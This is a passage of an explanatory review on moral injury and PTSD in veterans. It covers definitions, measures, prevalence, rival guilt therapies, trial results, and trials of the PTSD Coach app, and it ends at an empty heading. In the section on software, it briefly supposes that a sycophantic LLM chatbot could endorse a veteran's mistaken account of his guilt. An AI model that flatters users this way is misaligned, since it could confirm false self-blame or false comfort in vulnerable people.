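# Digital and AI support tools for military moral injury and trauma: what the evidence shows

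## Moral injury, PTSD and the kinds of digital tool

Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of trust after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs, or after being betrayed by others. Unlike moral injury, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. Its symptoms are intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, negative mood and beliefs, and heightened arousal after a trauma. Many veterans have both. Veterans and serving personnel can now seek help from phone apps, online courses, veterans' forums and chatbots, with or without a therapist. Whether such help works depends on which problem it addresses and how researchers measure change in that problem.

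### The event and the injury

In *Moral Injury*, Litz and Walker (2025) trace the term to the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who in 1994 compared Vietnam veterans whose leaders had betrayed them with Achilles under Agamemnon. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues widened the term to include soldiers' own actions. They also distinguished the event itself, called a *potentially morally injurious event*, from its aftermath. The word "potentially" matters because most people who live through such an event do not develop moral injury.

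Researchers usually sort these events by the person's part in them. In *Moral injury prevention and intervention*, Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025) give an example of a committed act, in which a soldier obeys an order to fire at an enemy combatant and kills civilian bystanders. A person may also fail to prevent an act, as when a soldier stands by while a colleague mistreats a prisoner. Litz and Walker give an example of betrayal, in which a superior sexually assaulted a service member, covered it up and harassed her, and the military eventually discharged her without redress. Some events can fit more than one category. A soldier whose faulty weapon left him unable to stop a suicide bomber might blame himself, whoever issued the weapon, or both.

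Researchers still disagree about how severe the aftermath must be to count as moral injury. Litz and Walker require that it seriously impair a person's life through changes in some or all of six areas: how they see themselves and others, how harshly they judge, their relationships, their moral emotions, self-sabotage, and their sense of meaning. They call less severe cases moral distress. VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, require only persistent distress after an experience that threatens someone's sense of goodness or of right and wrong. Their definition doesn't require wrongdoing, so an earthquake that shakes a believer's trust in God could qualify. A trial that recruited on this definition would be weak evidence about soldiers distressed by something they did.

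### Where it overlaps with PTSD

*The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* repeats the textbook contrast between PTSD, which centres on fear, and moral injury, which centres on violated belief. PTSD follows a threat to life or a comparable trauma, and the body keeps reacting as if the threat were near. Someone whose convoy hit a bomb may scan roadsides for years. With moral injury, someone who fired on a car and found a family inside may have been in no danger, but the conviction of being unforgivable persists. When other people did the wrong, anger and distrust tend to replace guilt.

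Moral injury and PTSD overlap in practice. Litz and Walker list haunting memories, avoidance, loss of pleasure and withdrawal from people as symptoms of both, and the PTSD criteria also include negative emotions and distorted blame. Litz and Walker object that the criteria put too much weight on distortion and do not separate blaming oneself from blaming others. This matters for treatment because some guilt may be accurate, and clinicians disagree about how to address it.

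*The role of measurement in moral injury care* (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much moral injury and PTSD overlap. It studied 645 American combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders who had all described a morally injurious event. Thirty-three had severe symptoms of moral injury, and 28 of those also screened positive for PTSD. Only three scored in the normal range for both PTSD and depression, which is weak evidence that moral injury is a separate condition. Somewhat better evidence comes from *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, an analysis of 1,232 people in the same occupations. Those who screened positive for moral injury had about three times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts and six times the odds of a past suicide attempt, after adjustment for other mental health problems. The margins of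 error are wide, and a survey at one point in time cannot establish cause. Still, lower PTSD scores do not show that a tool has helped with moral injury, which has to be measured separately.

### Questionnaires, interviews and the diagnostic manual

The measures for PTSD are settled. The PCL-5 is a questionnaire on which people rate, from 0 to 4, how much each of 20 symptoms bothered them in the past month. A total of 33 out of 80 is the usual threshold for probable PTSD. The CAPS-5 is an interview in which a clinician judges whether each symptom in the diagnostic criteria is present and how severe it is. It takes longer than the PCL-5 and requires a trained interviewer, but the interviewer can notice when the patient has misunderstood a question.

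Moral injury has no measure so well established. Much of the older research relied on the Moral Injury Events Scale, which mixes questions about what happened with questions about being troubled by it. Litz and Walker reject it as a measure of the injury and prefer the Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS), which Litz and an international group built from interviews with hundreds of serving personnel and veterans in five countries. Respondents pick their worst event and rate 14 statements about its effects in the past month, for a total between 0 and 56. Half the statements concern shame and half concern broken trust. Further questions cover daily functioning. Griffin and colleagues use a competing questionnaire that members of their own team helped to write, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale. Litz and Walker fault it for neglecting people whom others have wronged.

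Both instruments are checklists, and neither captures which value a person believes they violated. *Mapping moral injury*, published by de Goede, Boelen and colleagues in September 2026, presents an interview meant to fill that gap, the Clinical Interview for Moral Injury, military version (CIMI-M). It covers the event, the values at stake, the effects, and what the veteran wants to change. The version tested had 26 questions and 36 optional follow-ups, and clinicians set aside 90 minutes for it. The developers had dropped the phrase "in the past month" after early users complained that it made the conversation feel like a checklist. Eight veterans at two Dutch trauma centres rated the interview 7.6 out of 10 on average, and seven clinicians rated it 8.4. The CIMI-M helps clinicians plan treatment but does not produce a diagnosis. Its developers think a diagnostic interview would be premature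 while researchers still disagree about where moral injury begins.

The current American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, has no diagnosis of moral injury. It does now have a code, Z65.8, for a "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem"; the older wording covered only religious and spiritual problems. According to *Defining Moral Injury*, the new wording includes moral dilemmas, moral distress and moral injury, and the code marks an issue that may affect a patient's condition but is not itself a diagnosis. Clinicians can therefore record moral injury, but the code gives researchers and app developers no threshold for screening. Some specialists would prefer that moral injury not become a diagnosis. Several experts consulted for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* feared that a diagnosis would turn a sound moral response into an illness and draw attention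 away from the institutions responsible.

### How common they are

The newest PTSD figures for American veterans come from *National Trends in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Among US Military Veterans* (2026), a representative survey of 2,636 people. It found that 7.3% had probable PTSD in the past month and 14.4% had had it at some point in their lives. In 2019–2020, the figures from the same survey series were 5.0% and 9.4%. The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the survey gives the past-month figure as about 1.2 million veterans. The past-month rate was 16.1% among those aged 18 to 44 and 2.8% among those over 60. It was 13.3% among veterans who get most of their care from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), compared with 5.1% among those who go elsewhere. These figures come from the PCL-5 questionnaire, without interviews. The researchers used a stricter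 threshold than usual, 38, and kept it the same across the years, so a change of threshold cannot explain the rise.

*The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, by Litz, Walker and colleagues, gives the best estimate for moral injury. It surveyed 3,002 veterans in November 2023, and almost 45% reported a potentially morally injurious event. Only 5.9% of the whole sample had moral injury, which corresponds to roughly 955,000 veterans nationally, and another 4.1% had moral distress. Moral injury was most strongly linked to veterans' own acts or failures to act. These were the worst event for 30% of those with moral injury, but for only 10% of those who had been through a potentially morally injurious event without lasting trouble.

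The 5.9% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on where the threshold is set. Litz and colleagues counted any MIOS score of 31 or more as moral injury, which is one and a half standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread). They chose this threshold because such scores are statistically unusual, as there is no accepted clinical interview to check it against. Another survey found 6.5% among veterans, but it used the other questionnaire, a different kind of threshold and a sample with a larger share of people who had been to war, so the similar result is only mildly reassuring. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 recalled a morally challenging situation on deployment, and only eight of them scored above the cut-off.

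Both American surveys included events from any part of life, so neither figure counts only people harmed by war. Only a third of the veterans in the moral injury survey had deployed to a war zone. In the PTSD survey, the event respondents most often named as their worst was the sudden death of a relative or close friend.

### What keeps people from care

The usual case for software is that clinics are far away or have waiting lists, appointments clash with work, and serving soldiers may worry about how a record of treatment will affect their careers. The veterans who tried the CIMI-M were on a waiting list. Moral injury adds other obstacles. People with severe symptoms in the study by Griffin and colleagues scored high on a statement about not seeking support because others would not understand. Some may also be turned away, since trials of treatments for moral injury have mostly admitted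 people based on a PTSD score. Williamson and colleagues report that clinicians may be unsure what to offer because they lack validated treatments and accessible training. Software can reduce travel and waiting, but it cannot make up for the lack of a validated treatment.

Litz and Walker consider self-help, alone or with support from someone who is not a fully qualified professional, suitable for moral distress, but suggest that moral injury may need more. An app used without human involvement cannot reliably distinguish between the two.

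ter Heide, de Goede and colleagues (2022), in *Development of an online supportive treatment module for moral injury*, add some reasons that apply even to people already in treatment. Patients can work at home at their own pace, which keeps distress low, and can go back over an explanation that they did not take in the first time. But reviewers of the module pointed out that distrustful patients might balk at typing their worst memory into a website. One suggested offering them a notebook.

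### Seven kinds of tool

Much of the confusion about "digital" or "AI" support comes from grouping tools that have little in common. Two questions separate them fairly well: where the words on the screen come from, and whether another person would notice if the user got worse. A rule-based chatbot replies from scripts that people wrote in advance. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is trained on huge amounts of text and composes a new reply each time.

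| Kind of tool | Where the words come from | Who might notice a user getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-guided app, such as the VA's PTSD Coach | Fixed lessons, exercises and questionnaires | Usually only the user |
| Programme with a human guide | Fixed lessons, plus feedback from a therapist or coach | The guide, at the next contact |
| Online peer network | Other veterans | Members, and moderators if there are any |
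| Rule-based chatbot | Scripts | Nobody, unless the designers built in an alert |
| LLM chatbot built for care | An LLM working under a care team's instructions | Staff, if the service has them review conversations |
| General-purpose LLM chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Grok or Claude | An LLM made for almost any task | Usually nobody involved in the user's care |
| Tool for clinicians only, for example to draft notes or rehearse a conversation | Software, with a clinician deciding what to use | The clinician |

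The module that ter Heide and colleagues built belongs in the second row. It has eight chapters of text, video and written assignments. When a patient finishes a chapter, the therapist receives an email and writes back to the patient.

A clinical team can read every sentence of a script before any veteran does, but it can only test samples of an LLM's output and hope that the rest is similar. However, a script can't respond to the particulars of what someone did, which are often central to moral injury. A chatbot built for care may run on the same underlying model as a general-purpose one, in which case the two differ in their instructions, testing and route to a human being. Veterans can open a general-purpose chatbot without a referral, and some already use one for this kind of support. Some products also fit more than one row of the table, such as a self-guided app that adds a chat window.

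### Reading a trial

Researchers report results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the survey by Litz and colleagues, veterans with moral injury averaged 41.6 on the PCL-5 and those with moral distress averaged 26.6. The standard deviation within each group was about 16, so the 15-point gap gives a *d* of 0.95. A *d* can also describe change over time in a single group, but it then usually overstates the effect of treatment, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway.

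A randomised controlled trial deals with that problem by assigning the tool at random. Often the comparison group is a waitlist control, whose members get the tool only after the trial ends. This accounts for improvement that comes with time, but not for the effects of attention and hope. People on the waitlist may also put off looking for other help, which makes the tool look better than it is.

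Many studies in this field come before that stage. A feasibility study tests whether staff can deliver an intervention in its intended setting, and often whether patients find it tolerable. Such studies are small and mostly have no comparison group. The fifteen people who assessed the Dutch module included therapists, researchers, a chaplain and two patient representatives, neither in treatment at the time. Their average ratings ranged from 7.9 to 8.8 out of 10. These are high ratings for clarity and good sense, but they don't show whether the module helps people recover, because nobody had yet used it for that purpose.

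## Treatment theory: should guilt be challenged, accepted or repaired?

Therapists who treat moral injury disagree about what to do when a patient says "It was my fault." Some examine whether the statement is true. Others accept that it may be and help the patient make amends. A third group doesn't examine whether it is true and instead asks what the patient does when the thought comes up. Anyone who writes lessons for an app or instructions for a chatbot has to choose among these approaches or combine them.

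An invented case shows how they differ. A soldier is guarding a checkpoint at dusk when a car comes towards him without slowing. He fires and kills a couple and their two children. Ten years later he still thinks "I murdered that family", and he refuses to drive his own children anywhere. How far he is to blame depends on the details. Suppose he had fired a warning shot and then had three seconds to decide, in a week when a car bomb had killed two of his friends. Or suppose he skipped the warning shot because he was furious about the bomb and wanted revenge. The second version is plausible, since O'Brien, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury*, cite veterans who traced their own excessive violence to grief, anger and a wish for revenge after losing comrades.

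### Examining the belief

Cognitive processing therapy (CPT) is one of the VA's first-line treatments for PTSD. *Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Behavioral-based Psychotherapies for Moral Injury* (Walker, O'Donnell and Litz, 2024) notes that its developers designed it for civilian survivors of sexual assault, whose self-blame is usually mistaken. Over 12 sessions, therapist and patient look for "stuck points", distorted beliefs that keep the distress going. The therapist tests these beliefs through Socratic dialogue, asking open questions that let the patient examine a belief without being told it is wrong. Common distortions include hindsight bias, in which people judge a past decision by what they learned only afterwards, and taking responsibility for things largely outside one's control.

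*Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* (Murray and Ehlers, 2021) describes a related treatment and explains its methods in detail. In one method, the responsibility pie chart, the checkpoint soldier would list everyone and everything that contributed to the deaths, adding himself last, and give each a slice. The list might include the driver who didn't stop, the officer who put the checkpoint on a bend, and the people who had been sending car bombs. The therapist would also ask what he knew when he fired, and what he would say to another soldier who had done the same. If he said the shooting proved he was rotten to the core, the therapist would question whether he should judge his whole character by one act.

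In one worked case, a junior doctor called Tania believed she was 100% responsible for a patient's death. She had avoided reading the hospital's report, so she and her therapist read it together. It criticised her for acting late on a blood test, but it also listed other people's mistakes and concluded that the patient would probably have died anyway. Tania's estimate of her responsibility fell to 20%. She still found 20% unacceptable because she thought doctors had to be faultless, and the therapy addressed that belief next.

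Trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy focuses on guilt and shame and takes about six sessions. The therapist looks for errors in the patient's reasoning and also asks what purpose the guilt serves. The checkpoint soldier might feel that his guilt is the last thing he can do for the family, and the therapist would then look for a better way to honour them.

Prolonged exposure, the VA's other main PTSD treatment, has patients recount the memory repeatedly and approach situations they have been avoiding. Fear tends to fade with repetition, but Walker and colleagues note that nobody has established whether guilt does. The soldier might become able to drive past a roadblock and still be convinced that he is a murderer. Advocates of exposure therefore recommend discussing the circumstances after each retelling and adding amends as homework, which makes exposure much more like the other therapies.

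These therapists all accept that guilt can be justified. Murray and Ehlers say the belief "I've taken someone's life" may be entirely accurate, and they don't try to change it. When patients bear real responsibility, therapy turns to acceptance and making amends. One driver who had hit a child laid flowers at the site and committed to campaigning for lower speed limits.

### Repairing the wrong

Gray, Nash and Litz (2017) make the best-known objection to this approach in *When Self-Blame Is Rational and Appropriate*. They accept that Socratic questioning helps people who blame themselves for something they couldn't have foreseen. But in the angry version of the checkpoint case, the soldier did wrong and knows it. Questions about the fog of war will probably either have no effect on him or convince him that the therapist doesn't understand. If they succeed, he has learned a way to explain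 away the next shooting, which matters if he is about to deploy again. Gray and colleagues call this kind of comfort *moral reassurance* and contrast it with *moral repair*, in which a person faces what happened, tolerates the pain and does something to make amends.

They also argue that military standards of blame are stricter than civilian ones. A soldier may hold himself responsible for whatever his weapon does, even in the three-second version, and a civilian therapist has little authority to tell him otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in an earlier therapy group, where the veterans knew they were not solely to blame but refused to give up their sense of responsibility.

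Defenders of CPT replied in *Correcting Misperceptions About Cognitive Processing Therapy to Treat Moral Injury* (2017). They agreed that guilt after war may be accurate and denied that CPT assumes otherwise. They argued that Socratic questioning is still useful in such cases, and that it was premature to call CPT insufficient without a study showing it. Both sides therefore accept that guilt can be accurate, but they disagree about how much of the therapy should go into questioning it and whether CPT gives therapists enough guidance once the questioning is done. Gray and colleagues found that the CPT manual mentioned forgiveness and restitution but gave no instructions for working on them.

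Their own treatment, adaptive disclosure, has such instructions. *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) describes the treatment as a "yes–and" approach, in contrast to the "yes–but" of cognitive therapy. The patient imagines confessing to a compassionate moral authority, such as a trusted relative, and then speaks that person's reply aloud. The checkpoint soldier might choose his grandmother. Patients commonly voice alarm and disappointment, along with advice to repair what they can and a reminder that they have also done good. The enhanced version adds letters, for example to people the patient harmed, and meditation on compassion.

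Impact of Killing treatment combines questioning with repair. *Treatment for Moral Injury* (Burkman, Gloria and colleagues, 2022) describes its ten sessions, which are for veterans who have killed or feel responsible for a death. Early on, the veteran fills in a questionnaire of beliefs that other veterans have expressed, such as "I deserve to suffer for killing." The therapist questions some of these beliefs in the third and fourth sessions and sets others aside as painful but true. In the angry version, the soldier could question whether he deserves to suffer for life and leave alone the belief that he fired out of rage.

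From the fifth session the therapy turns to acceptance and then forgiveness. Many veterans resist self-forgiveness because it sounds like excusing what they did, so the therapist asks what they mean by the word and whether they hold other people to the same standard. The soldier would then write a letter to the family, without sending it, saying what he did and how it affected them, and asking for their forgiveness. Later letters might be to the person he was before the war, or from someone he trusts. In the last sessions he would make a plan for amends. In UCSF's *Talk Therapy with ‘Self-Forgiveness’ Focus Eases PTSD in Vets Who Have Killed* (2017), Shira Maguen, the psychologist who developed the treatment, mentions tutoring children or going back to the country where the killing happened.

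### Leaving the belief alone

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) teaches people to act on their values while painful thoughts are present. In *Acceptance and commitment therapy for moral injury*, Borges, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026) argue that no empirical method can show whether a moral judgement is correct, so a therapist who labels one as distorted risks acting as a moral authority. They define moral injury by what people do to escape their moral pain rather than by how intense that pain is.

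Their example is close to the checkpoint case. A veteran killed a child while returning fire at a fighter who had positioned himself behind women and children. Years later, seeing his own children sets off the thoughts "I am a monster" and "I will harm them", so he keeps away from them. The therapist wouldn't dispute either thought. With the checkpoint soldier, the therapist would ask what he does when "I murdered that family" comes into his head, and what happens next. He might say that he hands his wife the car keys, feels relieved and misses another of his daughter's football matches. The therapist would then ask whether this helps him be the father he wants to be.

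In one group exercise, patients imagine a tug of war with their pain across a pit. They have been pulling for years and the pain is still there, so the group leader suggests dropping the rope. Later the group considers the idea that the pain comes from something they value. The soldier's shame shows how much he cares about children's safety, and he can act on that value with his own children.

O'Brien and colleagues think this approach defines moral injury too narrowly, as a way of coping, and leaves out features such as feeling like an outsider. ISTSS's *Bringing philosophy to bear on moral injury and PTSD construct validation*, a commentary on earlier work by Farnsworth, objects to the idea that moral statements can't be true or false. A patient who comes to think that "I let them down" can't be true or false is likely to respond to it differently in therapy. Under this approach, the soldier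 in the three-second version could learn to live well with the thought that he is a murderer, when a few questions might have shown him that he isn't one.

### When the therapist gets it wrong

The evidence that challenging accurate guilt does harm is mostly anecdotal. Burkman and colleagues report that several veterans in their larger trial had earlier failed to finish a standard PTSD therapy, in some cases partly because the therapist had questioned appropriate guilt. Because these veterans had sought out another treatment, their cases are weak evidence of how often this happens.

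Confirming distorted guilt gets less attention but could be as harmful. If the therapist in the three-second version went straight to a letter asking the family's forgiveness, the soldier could reasonably conclude that a professional also thought he had committed murder. Murray and Ehlers warn that people who believe they deserve punishment may harm themselves, and they look for distortions before turning to amends.

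The best evidence in CPT's favour comes from Limdi, Szoke and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between higher exposure to potentially morally injurious events*. They followed 738 service members and veterans through a two-week programme with 16 individual sessions of CPT. Those with more exposure to morally injurious events blamed themselves more at the start but about as much as the others by the end. Their negative beliefs about the world also decreased, but remained slightly higher than the others'. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment*, a review, describes a similar three-week programme with 161 participants, in which PTSD and depression improved equally whether or not participants had a history of such events.

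These results make it hard to argue that CPT fails people with moral injury. But neither programme had a comparison group, and the questionnaire that Limdi and colleagues used can't distinguish accurate from mistaken self-blame. One of its self-blame items reads "The event happened because of the way I acted." That is true for the checkpoint soldier, yet agreeing with it raises his score. Nearly half the participants were in treatment for military sexual trauma, where self-blame is much more likely to be mistaken.

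Limdi and colleagues suggest that CPT might help a veteran who feels he should have protected civilians reach a healthier belief, such as "I did the best I could with the resources I had". Gray and colleagues had earlier used almost the same sentence, "I did the best I could", as an example of moral reassurance. That belief would be an accurate correction for the soldier who had three seconds to decide, but it would falsely comfort the one who fired in anger.

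### What the trials found

Two of the larger trials used present-centred therapy as the comparison. Patients in this therapy get a therapist's regular attention and help with current problems but don't work through the past, which makes it a much tougher comparison than a waitlist. The newest, *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War* (Maguen, Gloria and colleagues, 2026), tested Impact of Killing treatment at three VA health systems. *Restore and Rebuild (R & R)* is a small pilot of a British treatment that clinicians and patients designed together. The treatment covers processing the event, self-compassion, connection with others and core values.

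| Treatment | Participants | Comparison | Result after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of Killing, pilot (Burkman and colleagues) | 33 veterans | Waitlist | PTSD and general psychiatric symptoms improved more |
| Impact of Killing, multi-site (Maguen and colleagues) | 100 veterans | Present-centred therapy | Functioning better on one of two main measures (*d* = 0.51); PTSD and moral injury also improved more |
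| Enhanced adaptive disclosure (Litz and colleagues) | 174 veterans | Present-centred therapy | Functioning (*d* = 0.15) and PTSD (*d* = 0.39) better |
| Guilt reduction therapy (Williamson and colleagues) | 74 veterans in the treatment group | Supportive therapy | PTSD, depression and shame fell; quality of life unchanged |
| ACT for moral injury, pilot (Borges and colleagues) | 74 veterans | Randomised control group | Acceptable and feasible online; functioning may improve |
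| Restore and Rebuild (*Restore and Rebuild (R & R)*) | 20 UK veterans | None | PTSD, depression, alcohol misuse and moral injury distress fell |

The multi-site Impact of Killing trial is the strongest evidence so far that talking directly about killing helps. Both groups improved, but patients in Impact of Killing treatment improved by about 3.5 points more on a 30-point scale of disruption to work, social and family life. The groups did not differ on a broader measure of quality of life. The PTSD improvements lasted to the six-month follow-up, according to Angelo's *Treating Moral Injury* (2026). Patients rated their own functioning and knew which therapy they were getting, which may have inflated the difference. All but two patients were men. In 2024, Walker and colleagues found no randomised trial with moral injury as its primary endpoint, and this trial doesn't fill that gap because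 moral injury was only a secondary outcome.

The adaptive disclosure trial is less encouraging, because the therapy's advantage over present-centred therapy had disappeared by the three- and six-month follow-ups. More than a third of patients did not complete treatment, and only 84 of the 174 completed the six-month assessment. Litz and colleagues also describe an earlier trial that compared the original version with CPT among active-duty marines and sailors. Adaptive disclosure was no less effective than CPT for PTSD, depression or functioning. If questioning guilt were as damaging as its critics fear, CPT should have done worse, at least on average.

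Restore and Rebuild took 20 weekly sessions, all online and with the same therapist. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the treatment, the therapist or the passage of five months. The ACT pilot was meant only to prepare for a larger trial, which is now under way. Earlier ACT research gives some reason for caution. *Traumatized German soldiers with moral injury* found that shame did not fall significantly and that benefits for moral injury did not last. ACT therapists might say they did not aim to reduce shame, but patients may have hoped for it.

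Reviewers rate this research poorly overall. Williamson and colleagues cite a rapid review that found weak methods in many studies from 2015 to 2022, and add that few studies record what kind of event participants had been through or how long ago it happened. In 2017, Gray and colleagues called for research comparing reassurance with repair in people who had done something wrong. None of the trials in the table made this comparison, so the choice between the two still rests largely on theory and clinical experience.

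### What software would have to do

Software that responds to guilt has to tell accurate guilt from distorted guilt, which is difficult even for specialists. Impact of Killing therapists use a questionnaire, a writing exercise and at least two sessions of discussion. Even then, new details sometimes show that a belief that seemed open to question needs acceptance. An app with fixed lessons could offer a path for each kind of guilt and let users choose, but a man convinced that he is a murderer would probably choose wrongly. An LLM can ask follow-up questions, and tools such as Socrates 2.0 already use LLMs for Socratic dialogue.

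The right question in this case is whether there was a warning shot, and a program has only the user's word for the answer. The angry soldier may be too ashamed to mention his anger, and the one who had three seconds may leave out the warning shot because he thinks it's an excuse. A therapist also depends on the patient's account, but can notice hesitation or, as Tania's therapist did, go through an official report with the patient. An LLM that tends to agree with the user, a problem known as sycophancy, could endorse either mistaken account. A therapist can ask ACT's questions without knowing who was to blame, so they would be a sensible default for software that can't establish the facts, although they don't correct a mistaken belief.

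Disclosure carries a legal risk as well. Murray and Ehlers tell therapists to learn the rules on confidentiality before a patient describes a serious crime. Britain's National Health Service allows staff to break confidentiality in some such cases, while privacy law in the United States prohibits therapists from reporting past crimes. A veteran who describes a crime to an app may not know which rules apply, or whether any do.

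The pace of treatment also matters. Impact of Killing treatment ideally follows earlier trauma therapy. It begins with a safety plan, the therapist stays nearby while the veteran fills in the questionnaire, and forgiveness doesn't come up until the sixth week. When patients are very ashamed, Murray and Ehlers may look for facts that explain the patients' actions before asking for a detailed account. A chatbot available all night could take someone from a first confession to writing a letter to the dead in an hour. Its users might also be at higher risk than the people in the trials. Anyone can download an app, but Maguen and colleagues excluded veterans with recent suicidal behaviour or serious alcohol or drug problems.

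A machine may also lack standing to forgive. Ordinarily only the person who suffered a wrong can forgive it, and everyone in the car is dead. Burkman and colleagues describe some veterans who believe that only the victim or God can forgive, and that forgiving themselves would violate their faith. If they are right, "you are forgiven" means nothing from either a chatbot or a therapist.

The treatments described here avoid this problem because the therapist never does the forgiving. In adaptive disclosure, the patient chooses the moral authority and speaks the reply himself. In Impact of Killing treatment, he asks the dead for forgiveness in a letter that nobody answers. A program could prompt either exercise without needing the moral standing to forgive. But if an LLM played the grandmother, or the mother in the car, and wrote the absolution, the soldier would no longer have to work out what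 someone he respects would say to him, and the exercise depends on his doing so.

A therapist can still offer a soldier the acceptance of a person who could be appalled by his confession and who comes back the following week. A program can't be appalled, so its acceptance may be worth little to him, and a believer who wants absolution will still need a chaplain or a priest. But soldiers may find it easier to confess to a program because it can't be appalled. Burkman and colleagues found that veterans avoid talking about killing even in therapy, partly because they expect civilians to judge them, and that therapists avoid the subject too. Their questionnaire addresses this by showing veterans what others have already admitted to, and an app could do the same before a first appointment.

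## Controlled trials of apps and online programmes for PTSD in veterans

PTSD Coach, the most studied app, helps people get through moments of distress, whatever the cause, so using it doesn't require settling the argument about guilt. The VA's National Center for PTSD and the US Department of Defense created it, and anyone can download it free. Researchers have tested it with and without a clinician's help. They have also run trials of exposure apps, mindfulness apps and online therapy courses.

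### How PTSD Coach responds to distress

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates programmes, lists four sections in the app. One explains PTSD and its treatments. Another has a symptom questionnaire and a graph of past scores. A third has emergency and crisis numbers, ways to find a professional, and a list of friends or relatives the user has chosen as supporters.

The fourth section, Manage Symptoms, is for moments of distress. The user rates their distress and, depending on the rating, the app offers a coping tool such as paced breathing, muscle relaxation, a reassuring statement to repeat or a pleasant activity. The user then rates their distress again. If it has fallen, the app encourages them to keep using that tool; otherwise, it suggests a different one.

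PTSD Coach doesn't work directly on memories of the trauma or beliefs about it, so specialists don't count it as trauma-focused treatment. Suppose the checkpoint soldier opens the app after a car brakes hard outside his house. He rates his distress as high, does the breathing exercise and feels calmer. The exercise doesn't address his belief that he murdered a family, and he still holds it.

### PTSD Coach without a clinician

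Kuhn, Kanuri and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Smartphone App for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, recruited 120 adults through flyers, news coverage, social media and Craigslist. They gave 62 the app for three months and put the other 58 on a waitlist. Most participants were women, and none was in treatment for PTSD. Combat was the trauma for only 2% of the app group and 3% of the waitlist group. Physical assault was the most common trauma. The trial is therefore weak evidence about veterans, even though the VA helped create the app.

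PTSD symptoms, depression and daily functioning all improved more in the app group than in the waitlist group, but the groups' average scores at the end of the three months did not differ significantly. Both results can be true because the first compares change and the second compares final scores. If the app users started out slightly worse, a larger improvement could bring them level with the waitlist group. More app users than waitlist members had a clinically significant improvement in PTSD. The app didn't raise people's confidence in coping with their symptoms any more than waiting did, even though it teaches coping.

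An earlier pilot compared one month of app use with a waitlist in 49 people. The effect was small (*d* = 0.25) and could have been due to chance. Both trials used waitlists, which tend to make a tool look more effective than it is.

### PTSD Coach with a clinician

*A Randomized Clinical Trial of Clinician-Supported PTSD Coach in VA Primary Care* (Possemato, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 234 veterans, nine in ten of them men, who scored at least 33 on the PCL-5 and were not in treatment for PTSD. Half got the app and four 20- to 30-minute sessions with a mental health clinician over eight weeks. The other half got the usual mental health care in the same primary care clinics. This was a harder test than a comparison with no treatment, because 86% of the usual-care group saw someone or took medication during the eight weeks.

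In the first session, the clinician showed the veteran how the app worked, and the veteran filled in its questionnaire, chose a problem to work on and tried a tool or two. At home, veterans were supposed to use the tools daily and complete the questionnaire weekly. In later sessions, they reviewed their graphed scores with the clinician and discussed what had helped. At the end, the clinician used the latest score to recommend either further treatment or continuing with the app. Four in five veterans completed all four sessions, and 91% of all participants completed the assessment after treatment.

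The app made no difference on the trial's main measure of PTSD, the CAPS-5 interview, where scores fell by 3.8 points in both groups. On the self-reported PCL-5, the app group improved more (*d* = 0.28). Unlike the interviewers, the veterans knew which treatment they had received, and those who liked the programme may have rated their symptoms as milder. The interview may also not be sensitive enough to detect a small change. A cautious reader would give more weight to the interview, because the researchers chose it as their main measure before the trial began.

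Even the self-reported benefit may have come from extra appointments rather than the app. Veterans in the app group averaged 3.9 sessions with a clinician during the eight weeks, compared with 2.2 in usual care. The programme also did not clearly lead people into specialist treatment. Among those who still had serious symptoms afterwards, 36% of the app group and 24% of the usual-care group went on to at least two specialist visits, a difference that could be due to chance. Depression improved equally in both groups. Veterans liked the programme more than usual care, with 91% saying they got the amount of treatment they wanted, compared with 73%.

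A smaller South African trial had a better result on the CAPS-5 interview. *A counsellor-supported ‘PTSD Coach’ intervention versus enhanced Treatment-as-Usual* gave 32 people the app with a counsellor's help and 30 an improved version of usual care. Scores fell further in the app group, and the gap was clearest three months after treatment. Nearly nine in ten participants were women from the general community, in a place where treatment is scarce. An app with some human help may add more there than in VA clinics that already employ mental health staff.

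### What the effect size means in points

An effect size of 0.28 is about 3 points on the 80-point PCL-5. Possemato and colleagues give the standard error of each average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For the 115 veterans in the app group, the standard error at the start was 1.05, so the standard deviation was roughly 1.05 × √115, or 11 points, and 0.28 × 11 is about 3. This is close to the difference in the raw averages, which fell by 9.8 points in the app group and 6.5 in the usual-care group, a difference of 3.3.

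The researchers counted a fall of 15 points as reliable change, meaning more than the questionnaire's imprecision would normally produce. The app's average advantage over usual care was about 3 points. But the 15-point threshold applies to one person's change over time, and a small average difference can include larger benefits for some people. In the app group, 34% of veterans improved by at least 15 points, compared with 18% in usual care. If the veterans' own ratings can be trusted, about one extra veteran improved reliably for every six who used the app.

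### Exposure on a phone

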